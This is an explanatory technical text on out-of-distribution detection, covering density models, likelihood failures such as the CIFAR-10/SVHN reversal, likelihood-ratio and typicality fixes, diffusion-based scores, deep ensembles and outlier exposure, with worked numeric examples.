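A classifier's features record only what the network needed for its own task, and learning them usually takes class labels. A density model needs no labels and works on the inputs themselves. It estimates a probability density $p(x)$, which is high where training inputs are crowded together and low where they are sparse. The anomaly score is then

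$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

Christopher Bishop proposed this use of density in 1994. Part of its appeal is that a density must integrate to one, so a model that raises it around the training data must lower it elsewhere. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Much of the later work on density scores tries to explain or fix this failure.

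### Four kinds of density model

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every training input and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training inputs, $D$ is the number of values in each, $K$ is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. Suppose a sensor's training readings were 1, 2 and 4. With a bandwidth of 1, the density is 0.179 at a reading of 3 and 0.0015 at 7, so the scores are 1.72 and 6.52. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the density is practically zero at 3 too, so the detector flags an ordinary reading.

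A kernel density estimate works only if some training inputs lie near the new one. Two random samples from a standard Gaussian are about 4 units apart in 8 dimensions, but about 78 units apart in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) says density scoring might work for kernel estimates on low-dimensional data, but not in general for deep networks on high-dimensional data. A kernel estimate can handle LunarLander's eight-number observations but not camera images.

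A normalising flow learns an invertible function $f$ that turns inputs into noise from a known distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. Its density is exact:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. If $f$ turns a temperature $x$ into $(x - 20)/2$, a reading of 24 becomes 2, where the Gaussian density is 0.054. Since $f$ halves all distances, the density of the reading is half that, 0.027.

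RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows for images, consist of many coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the input, $x_a$, unchanged and uses it to shift and scale the other part:

$$y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) \odot e^{s(x_a)}$$

Neural networks compute the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$. The layer is easy to invert because $x_a$ is still available afterwards, and its volume term is the sum of the values in $s$.

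Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict each value from the ones before it, so $\log p(x) = \sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_{<d})$. If such a model gives the three pixels of an image probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the image has a probability of 0.36 and a score of $-\log 0.36 \approx 1.02$.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, describes each input by a short code $z$. Its encoder proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes, and its decoder gives the distribution of inputs for each code. The exact density would require an average over all codes, so the model computes a lower bound on it instead:

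$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises a code distribution that differs from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution of codes assumed in advance. If the negative of this bound is used as the anomaly score, an input can get a high score because its density is low or only because the bound is loose.

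### Reconstruction error

An ordinary autoencoder also has an encoder $e$ and a decoder $g$, but it defines no density. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert^2$. The network learns to compress training inputs into a small code and reconstruct them, and ideally it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly.

Suppose two thermometers in the same room always agreed during training and read between 15 and 25 degrees. An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average of the two readings and output it twice. It reconstructs the pair (20, 24) as (22, 22), a squared error of 8, so the detector can flag the disagreement. But the pair (90, 90) has an error of 0, although it is far from every training reading. A good density model would give that pair a very low density.

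With a two-number code, the autoencoder could copy both readings, so the error would be 0 for every pair. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the general case, in which an autoencoder with a large code and a flexible network approaches a function that returns any input unchanged. Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss penalises only bad reconstructions of training inputs, not good reconstructions of other inputs. A network that has learned to rebuild photographs from edges and smooth patches can often rebuild an image of a house number the same way.

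Simple images are the easiest to reconstruct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) examined the images to which a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest and lowest likelihoods. Those with the highest likelihoods tended to have dull backgrounds and pixel values close to those of the average image, which kept their reconstruction error low.

One practical advantage of reconstruction is that the error at each pixel shows where the input looks wrong. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used these errors to locate the anomalies that had caused a liver segmentation program to fail.

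### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number images. They trained a second Glow on Fashion-MNIST, small grey images of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They report density in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$. This is itself an anomaly score, and a lower value marks an image as more normal.

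| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |
| One constant colour | 0.589 | 0.339 |

House numbers from SVHN score about one bit per dimension lower than the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions this adds up to some 3,300 bits, so a house number's density is typically $2^{3300}$ times higher. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted lower, so a few odd images don't explain the difference. Both models do give random pixels anomalous scores, so a researcher who tested only on noise would have concluded that the method works.

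A series of further experiments ruled out easy explanations:

- PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets, so it isn't peculiar to flows. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also preferred house numbers.
- The model was smaller than the published Glow but nearly as good, with 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35.
- SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped.
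- Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged.
- The volume term was the part of the formula that favoured SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and it still gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

The reversal depends on which dataset in a pair the model is trained on. Glow correctly gives lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs when trained on house numbers, and to images of clothing when trained on handwritten digits. A benchmark that tests each pair in only one direction can therefore make the same score look excellent or useless, depending on which direction it uses.

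### Simple images and narrow distributions

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less. They approximate the log-density by a quadratic around the common mean $x_0$. For training data $p^*$ with covariance $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and OOD data $q$ with covariance $\Sigma_q$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{ \nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}) \right\}$$

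If the log-density curves downwards from the mean, data with a smaller variance stay closer to the peak and get a higher average log-density. Under a standard Gaussian, the log-density averages 0.5 below its peak for values with variance 1, but only 0.25 below for values with variance 0.5. For the constant-volume Glow, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters are, which fits the ensemble result. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the likelihood of images by making them greyer. They call the approximation crude, and it makes a firm prediction only for the constant-volume model.

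*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) emphasises complexity because likelihood models give better scores to images with little detail. The constant images in the table, which have no detail, get the best scores of any input.

The problem also occurs outside images. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a sequence model on DNA from known bacteria and used DNA from other bacteria as OOD data. The likelihood separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and doesn't by itself show that a species is new.

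### The typical set

A second explanation, from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution don't usually lie where its density is highest. For a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions,

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{D}{2} \log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

A sample $x$ from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has a squared length $\lVert x \rVert^2$ of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. The squared length is 0 at the mean, so the log-density there is about 500 higher than at a usual sample. The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 22. A density score therefore rates the mean as the most normal input possible, even though the Gaussian almost never produces a sample near it. Nearly all samples fall in a thin shell about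 32 units from the mean, which is this distribution's typical set.

House numbers could have a high density under a CIFAR-10 model for the same reason. If so, the model may be perfectly accurate, and the mistake is to treat high density as a sign that an input is normal.

### What flows learn from photographs

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers. A large scale raises the likelihood only if the shift first brings the values close to zero. Suppose the shift leaves an error of 0.1 at one pixel. Multiplying by 10 adds 2.3 to the log-density through the volume term and subtracts 0.5 because the value passed on is now 1. If the shift leaves an error of 1, the same scale yields a value of 10 and subtracts 50. Each layer therefore learns to predict the hidden part of the image from the visible part.

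The hidden and visible pixels usually alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the layer can guess each hidden pixel from its neighbours, which have similar colours in almost any image. A flow that learned to do this on photographs can do it just as well on house numbers, and large patches of one colour make it even easier.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by hiding the top or bottom half of the image instead. The flow learned a different shortcut, in which an early layer encoded information about one half in the other and the next layer decoded it. This worked even for handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. Narrowing the networks inside the layers worked better. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed the same. The change also helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but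 that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

The flows had enough capacity to separate datasets, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by training one to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. Ordinary training has no term that lowers the likelihood of other data. They also prove that for any density model, there is another with the same density at every training image and arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other images. Both models have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the network's design.

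### An error of the model, or of the score?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the models estimate the density wrongly. Their argument assumes that the training and OOD distributions don't overlap. An image of a house number then has zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, so a model that gives it a high density has made an error. They also question whether the OOD data that matter ever lie in regions where the true density is high, as the typical-set explanation requires.

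Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt the assumption. They point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their true density positive everywhere, including at images of house numbers. But with slight noise, the density at a house number would still be extremely low.

The evidence from the coupling layers favours the view that the models are inaccurate. Changing the network's design lowered the likelihood of digits without lowering that of clothing, which would be strange if the first flow had already been accurate. Estimation error and network design are compatible explanations, because the design explains which errors a flow makes. The typicality argument shows that a density score can fail even with an accurate model, but high dimension alone can't be the cause of these failures, because flows trained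 on 1,792 features of the same images put the datasets in the right order.

More training may not fix the estimation error. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained Glow models detect OOD inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and in most cases better.

### Why a perfect density isn't enough

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument would hold even if the density were exactly right. A sensor reading is one of many possible descriptions of the same event, and an invertible change of description loses no information. They propose as a principle that, given unlimited data, such a change shouldn't affect which events count as anomalies. Density scores violate it, because for $y = f(x)$

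$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a reading $x$ has the density $2x$ between 0 and 1. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so the first reading looks more anomalous. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, the density is $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere and the two readings look equally anomalous, although anyone can recover $x$ by taking the square root. If we record $z = x^4$, the density is $1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 for the first reading and 0.62 for the second, so the second looks more anomalous.

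Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change in how the data are represented can give points almost any ranking by density. Scoring by typicality doesn't avoid the problem, because a change to a uniform density makes every point equally typical. Fixing the distribution in advance, say as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, some transformation always leaves the distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly.

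In another of their examples, most of the 15,625 pixels in an image are nearly black, a few are white and even fewer are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white ones. But the white pixels fall in a range of colour values with a thousandth of the volume of the black pixels' range, so the two groups have the same density. A density score therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

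The theorem means that the choice of units is part of the method. Converting metres per second to kilometres per hour doesn't change the ranking of inputs, because it divides every density by the same number, but converting a sound level from pressure to decibels can, because a logarithm stretches small values more than large ones. Nobody designs sensors to mislead a detector, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't imply that density scores usually fail.

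A density model of normal data also doesn't show where the anomalies lie. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example with two Gaussians of variance 1, where normal readings have mean 0 and anomalies have mean 2. The correct density model, centred on 0, has an AUROC of 0.855 because it also flags low readings, which are almost never anomalies. A model wrongly centred on −10 fits the data very poorly but has an AUROC of 0.921, because it treats higher readings as more anomalous.

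Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that plain density is the optimal score if the OOD data are spread uniformly. Whether this assumption holds also depends on how the data are described, since data that are uniform in $x$ aren't uniform in $x^2$.

### Dividing by a background density

A score doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates if it is the ratio of two densities. For the density $2x$ and a uniform background on $[0,1]$, the ratio is $2x$. After the change to $y = x^2$, the two densities are 1 and $1/(2x)$, and the ratio is still $2x$. Using a ratio requires choosing the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

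Ren and colleagues train the background model on damaged copies of the training data. In DNA they replace each letter, with a probability of usually 0.1 to 0.2, by a random other one. This destroys the patterns that distinguish the known bacteria and roughly preserves the general statistics. With $p_\theta$ for the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ for the background model, the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \log p_{\theta_0}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

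Suppose a sequence from a known bacterium has a log-likelihood of −130 under the ordinary model and −136 under the background model, and a sequence from a new bacterium has −125 and −124. Plain likelihood makes the new bacterium look more normal. Subtracting the ordinary log-likelihood from the background one gives −6 for the known bacterium and 1 for the new one, so the new one is correctly scored as more unusual. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to requests typed to a digital assistant, training the background model on requests with random word substitutions, and found that plain likelihood was not enough to separate unsupported requests from supported ones.

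Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of damage using other OOD data. For DNA, they tuned on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on those discovered later, which is a sensible imitation of real use. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they tuned on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10.

Complexity correction avoids the second model by using an ordinary file compressor as the background. If $L(x)$ is the length of the compressed image in bits, the score is

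$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so this score is another likelihood ratio. For example, if a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.5 from the compressor, its score is 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.0. A house number that takes 2.4 and 3.4 scores −1.0, so it now counts as more anomalous than the photograph.

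*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares the repairs on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. These are the AUROCs for six of its eight OOD sets:

| OOD set | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
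| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both fix the well-known failure on MNIST, but each does worse on a case that plain likelihood handled. Averaged over all eight sets, AUROC rises from 0.85 with plain likelihood to 0.91 with the likelihood ratio, but falls to 0.80 with the complexity correction. Noise compresses badly, so the correction probably subtracts too much from its score. An evaluation that reports only the pair of datasets on which plain likelihood fails will not show this loss. The same loss could cause a robot to miss that its camera has become noisy, a fault that plain likelihood would have caught. The paper's own method, which regularises the model by image frequency, has an AUROC of at least 0.887 on every set.

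### Testing for typicality

The typicality test flags inputs whose log-density is unusual in either direction. For $M$ inputs it computes

$$s(x_1, \dots, x_M) = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right|$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over normal data. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the mean now scores about 500, and a usual sample scores around 20.

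Testing inputs in groups makes the test more sensitive. If an anomaly raises each input's log-density by 10, the shift is less than half a standard deviation for one input but more than two for the average of 25 independent inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in groups that are all normal or all OOD. Sensor streams come closer to meeting this condition, although 25 successive readings provide much less independent evidence than 25 separate images. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the test to single images and reports large gains on SVHN and on constant images.

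The test can't find anomalies whose likelihood is ordinary. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a vector with 31.6 in the first place and zeros everywhere else passes because it has the same length as a usual sample, even though 999 zeros clearly aren't random draws. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use this kind of evidence. Their flow turns an image into thousands of numbers that should look like independent draws from a known distribution, and a goodness-of-fit test checks whether they do. One image supplies enough numbers for the check, and they report that this goodness-of-fit test has no bias towards simple images.

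*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs each input before computing its likelihood, with larger perturbations for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of training examples. In-distribution inputs then receive higher likelihoods than out-of-distribution ones. This holds even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the comparison with the stored examples does much of the detecting. A fair test would include that similarity alone as a baseline.

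### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover images from copies with different amounts of added noise. It can then generate new images by starting from pure noise. A detector can use the model to score an input in several ways.

Like a VAE, a diffusion model gives a bound on the likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects this bound, a familiar weakness of likelihood-based scores. It added a correction for complexity and achieved results comparable to those of other generative models.

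The more common score is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to the input, has the diffusion model remove it and measures the difference from the original. Adding more noise erases more of the input, so the model can copy less of it, much as a small code limits copying in an autoencoder. But the model may still reconstruct OOD images as well as normal ones, or better (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026). *DUO*, the same paper, combines the error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are during denoising, and reports an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest baselines.

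*EigenScore* (2025) uses the diffusion model's uncertainty about which clean image produced a noisy one. The possible clean images tend to be more spread out when the input is unfamiliar, and the score adds up the largest components of this spread over several noise levels. On a hard comparison involving CIFAR-100, likelihood and simpler diffusion scores overlapped substantially between normal and OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes another group of methods, which skip reconstruction and use the path an image takes as the model adds noise to it.

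### Density over features and measurements

Density models detect OOD images better when they are fitted to features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to the features that an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet extracted from CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces. The flows for faces and for house numbers (SVHN) each detected the other two datasets with AUROCs close to 100%. The CIFAR-10 flow reached 73% against SVHN, which is modest for such different images, but it did tend to give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihoods. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) fits a diffusion model to the features of pretrained image encoders and also finds that it gives OOD images low likelihoods.

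A density or reconstruction detector that runs on a network's features misses the same kinds of inputs that feature scores miss. Researchers should therefore compare it with Mahalanobis distance on the same features, since that distance is already a simple density model.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on tables of measurements, where each column has its own meaning, and these flows gave in-distribution data a higher likelihood than out-of-distribution data. An agent's state, such as LunarLander's positions and velocities, is far more like a row of such a table than a photograph, so the house-number result is a poor reason to leave density scores out of a comparison on agent states.

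## Scoring by disagreement between models, and training on outliers

Output, feature and density scores all work with an already trained classifier. Two other methods require more training. The first trains several classifiers and uses the spread of their predictions as the anomaly score. The second shows the classifier examples of unfamiliar input during training, so that it learns to be unsure about them.

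### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same labelled data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. They got worse results with an older way of making the members differ, which is to train each one on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

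Near the training data, the same labels constrain all the networks. Far from it, each one extrapolates in its own way.

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, and engineers normally switch it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose four passes give "stop" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94 for a stop sign, and 0.95, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.25 for a billboard. The standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.29, so the billboard looks more anomalous, even though the first pass gave 0.95 for both.

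Gal and Ghahramani interpret each pass as a sample from a probability distribution over the network's weights, given the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible that dropout is an ensemble whose members share weights, especially when nobody has tuned the dropout rate on the training data. Their reason is that a distribution given the data has to depend on the data. Either way, the method works on any network already trained with dropout.

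### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a sign too worn for anyone to read, and more training images won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. An OOD detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble seems to offer a way to isolate.

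The usual method relies on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. For $M$ members with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. Two pairs of models show what it measures:

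| Predictions of the two models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both pairs have the same average, so any score computed from the average alone is the same for both. But the models in the first row confidently predict different classes, while those in the second row both give the classes about equal probability.

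Mutual information also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and $\bar p$. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of these divergences, which ranks inputs in the same order as the average.

Researchers dispute how well the formula captures lack of knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its inputs. Fog that hides a sign is irreducible noise if the only sensor is a camera, but adding radar might resolve it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find incoherencies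 in both terms and question whether the two should add up to a total.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several defects of mutual information, including that it is not highest under complete ignorance. If a large ensemble's probabilities for one of two classes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit if half the models are certain of one class and half of the other. The paper also cites 2025 work in which existing estimators became almost random once the data contained a non-trivial amount of noise.

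### How they fared under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with dropout, temperature scaling and several other methods. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and mainly measured accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right, for example, 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

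Every method got worse as the distortions grew stronger, and ensembles held up best. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks, but five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one under medium or strong distortion, so ensembles don't do better just because they have more parameters. Dropout usually beat temperature scaling, which had looked well calibrated on undistorted images. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over the weights did best instead, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet.

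Good calibration under distortion doesn't show that disagreement can separate OOD inputs from normal ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The AUROCs in per cent were:

| Score | Networks | Mean over nine OOD sets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
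|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 88.4 |
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0 | 78.2 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 90.8 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 82.0 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 5 | 88.2 | 79.7 | 91.1 |
| Average of the energy scores | 5 | 90.2 | 77.6 | 92.4 |

Mutual information needs five networks and does worse on average than MSP with one, because networks have to be confident before they can disagree much. Suppose two networks give an unfamiliar image (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and an ordinary but difficult image (0.95, 0.05) and (0.7, 0.3). The mutual information is 0.03 bits for the unfamiliar image and 0.09 bits for the ordinary one, so the ordinary image is wrongly ranked as more unfamiliar. The entropy of the averaged prediction ranks them correctly, at 1 bit for the unfamiliar image and 0.67 bits for the ordinary one. Mutual information did best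 on only one of the nine sets, ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a trained network was confident about them.

Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensembles help instead because each member is a detector with its own errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Their evidence is that the average of the members' entropies, which does not measure disagreement between them, did about as well as the entropy of the average prediction (88.1% against 88.2%).

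Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard. This is compatible with Xia and Bouganis's result, because Gillis and Trappenberg separate the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises it. The same five ResNets give an AUROC of 83.5% or 90.2% depending on the measure, so a results table labelled only "deep ensemble" is incomplete. On tabular medical data, *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimation does not enable reliable OOD detection. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested ensembles of networks that estimate an agent's future reward, and found that they did better than dropout on one control task and worse on another.

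### Members that agree and are wrong

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They had all learned from the same digits, so they made the same mistake.

The billboard can fool an ensemble in the same way. All five networks may learn to ignore its text and then classify it as a stop sign. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) points out that mutual information uses the average prediction in place of the true model's. When all the networks make the same error, the average contains it too, and the mutual information is close to zero.

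Some methods therefore train the members to disagree. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trains each member to give one arbitrary label to all the images in an unlabelled set, some of which are OOD. Regularisation stops the members from learning the false labels of the normal images, so they should disagree only on the OOD ones. The score is the average distance between the members' probabilities. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes another method, "Agree to Disagree", which adds a loss that encourages every pair of members to disagree on a separate set of OOD images. The 2024 paper proposes a way to do without that set. Ensembles that train on OOD images have an advantage over ordinary deep ensembles, which don't use them.

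An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, five times the memory of one network and five passes per input, although the networks can be trained in parallel. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the classification error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so the second five added little. Dropout needs less training and memory than an ensemble, but not necessarily less computation at test time. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes per image for dropout and ten for their ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some single-pass methods, which use distance or density in feature space, as top-tier for OOD detection with less computation.

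### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier on a large set of outliers as well as the normal data. For a classifier with $K$ classes that uses MSP as its score, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{normal}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

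The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. If the billboard were one of the outliers, its logits of 4, 1 and 0.5 would give a second term of 2.24, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. Training would reduce this difference by making the billboard's class probabilities more equal, which would also favor features that detect printed text. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

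In the main experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained image classifiers with this loss. For CIFAR, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and Places365, they used ImageNet-22K without the images in ImageNet-1K. The table gives the results of MSP before and after fine-tuning, averaged over several OOD sets, with OOD as the positive class.

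| Training data | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

Training on outliers hardly harmed classification. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, but it was only 4.26% when the outliers were included from the start of training.

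Training on outliers also helps density models detect house numbers. An autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 15.8% on house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues added a loss that penalises the model unless an outlier's negative log-density exceeds a normal image's by at least one unit per pixel. This raised the AUROC to 75.8%, which still leaves many house numbers undetected.

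### Do the gains extend to other outliers?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the network learns cues that generalise to unseen kinds of anomaly. Their example is a house-number classifier that got better at detecting emojis and letters after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. False alarms on the icon set that includes the emojis dropped from 11.4% to 0.3%. But this was an easy case, because plain MSP already had an AUROC of 96.4% on that set.

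Some of the individual results are less favourable than the averages. After exposure to outliers from ImageNet-22K, the Places365 classifier's AUROC rose from 63.0% to 86.5% on photographs from ImageNet-1K, which closely resemble those outliers. On new kinds of scene, which resemble the normal data, it rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. The CIFAR-100 classifier improved only from 75.4% to 75.7% against CIFAR-10 images. With the datasets reversed, a CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 87.9% to 93.3% against CIFAR-100 images, so the method can also help with near-OOD data.

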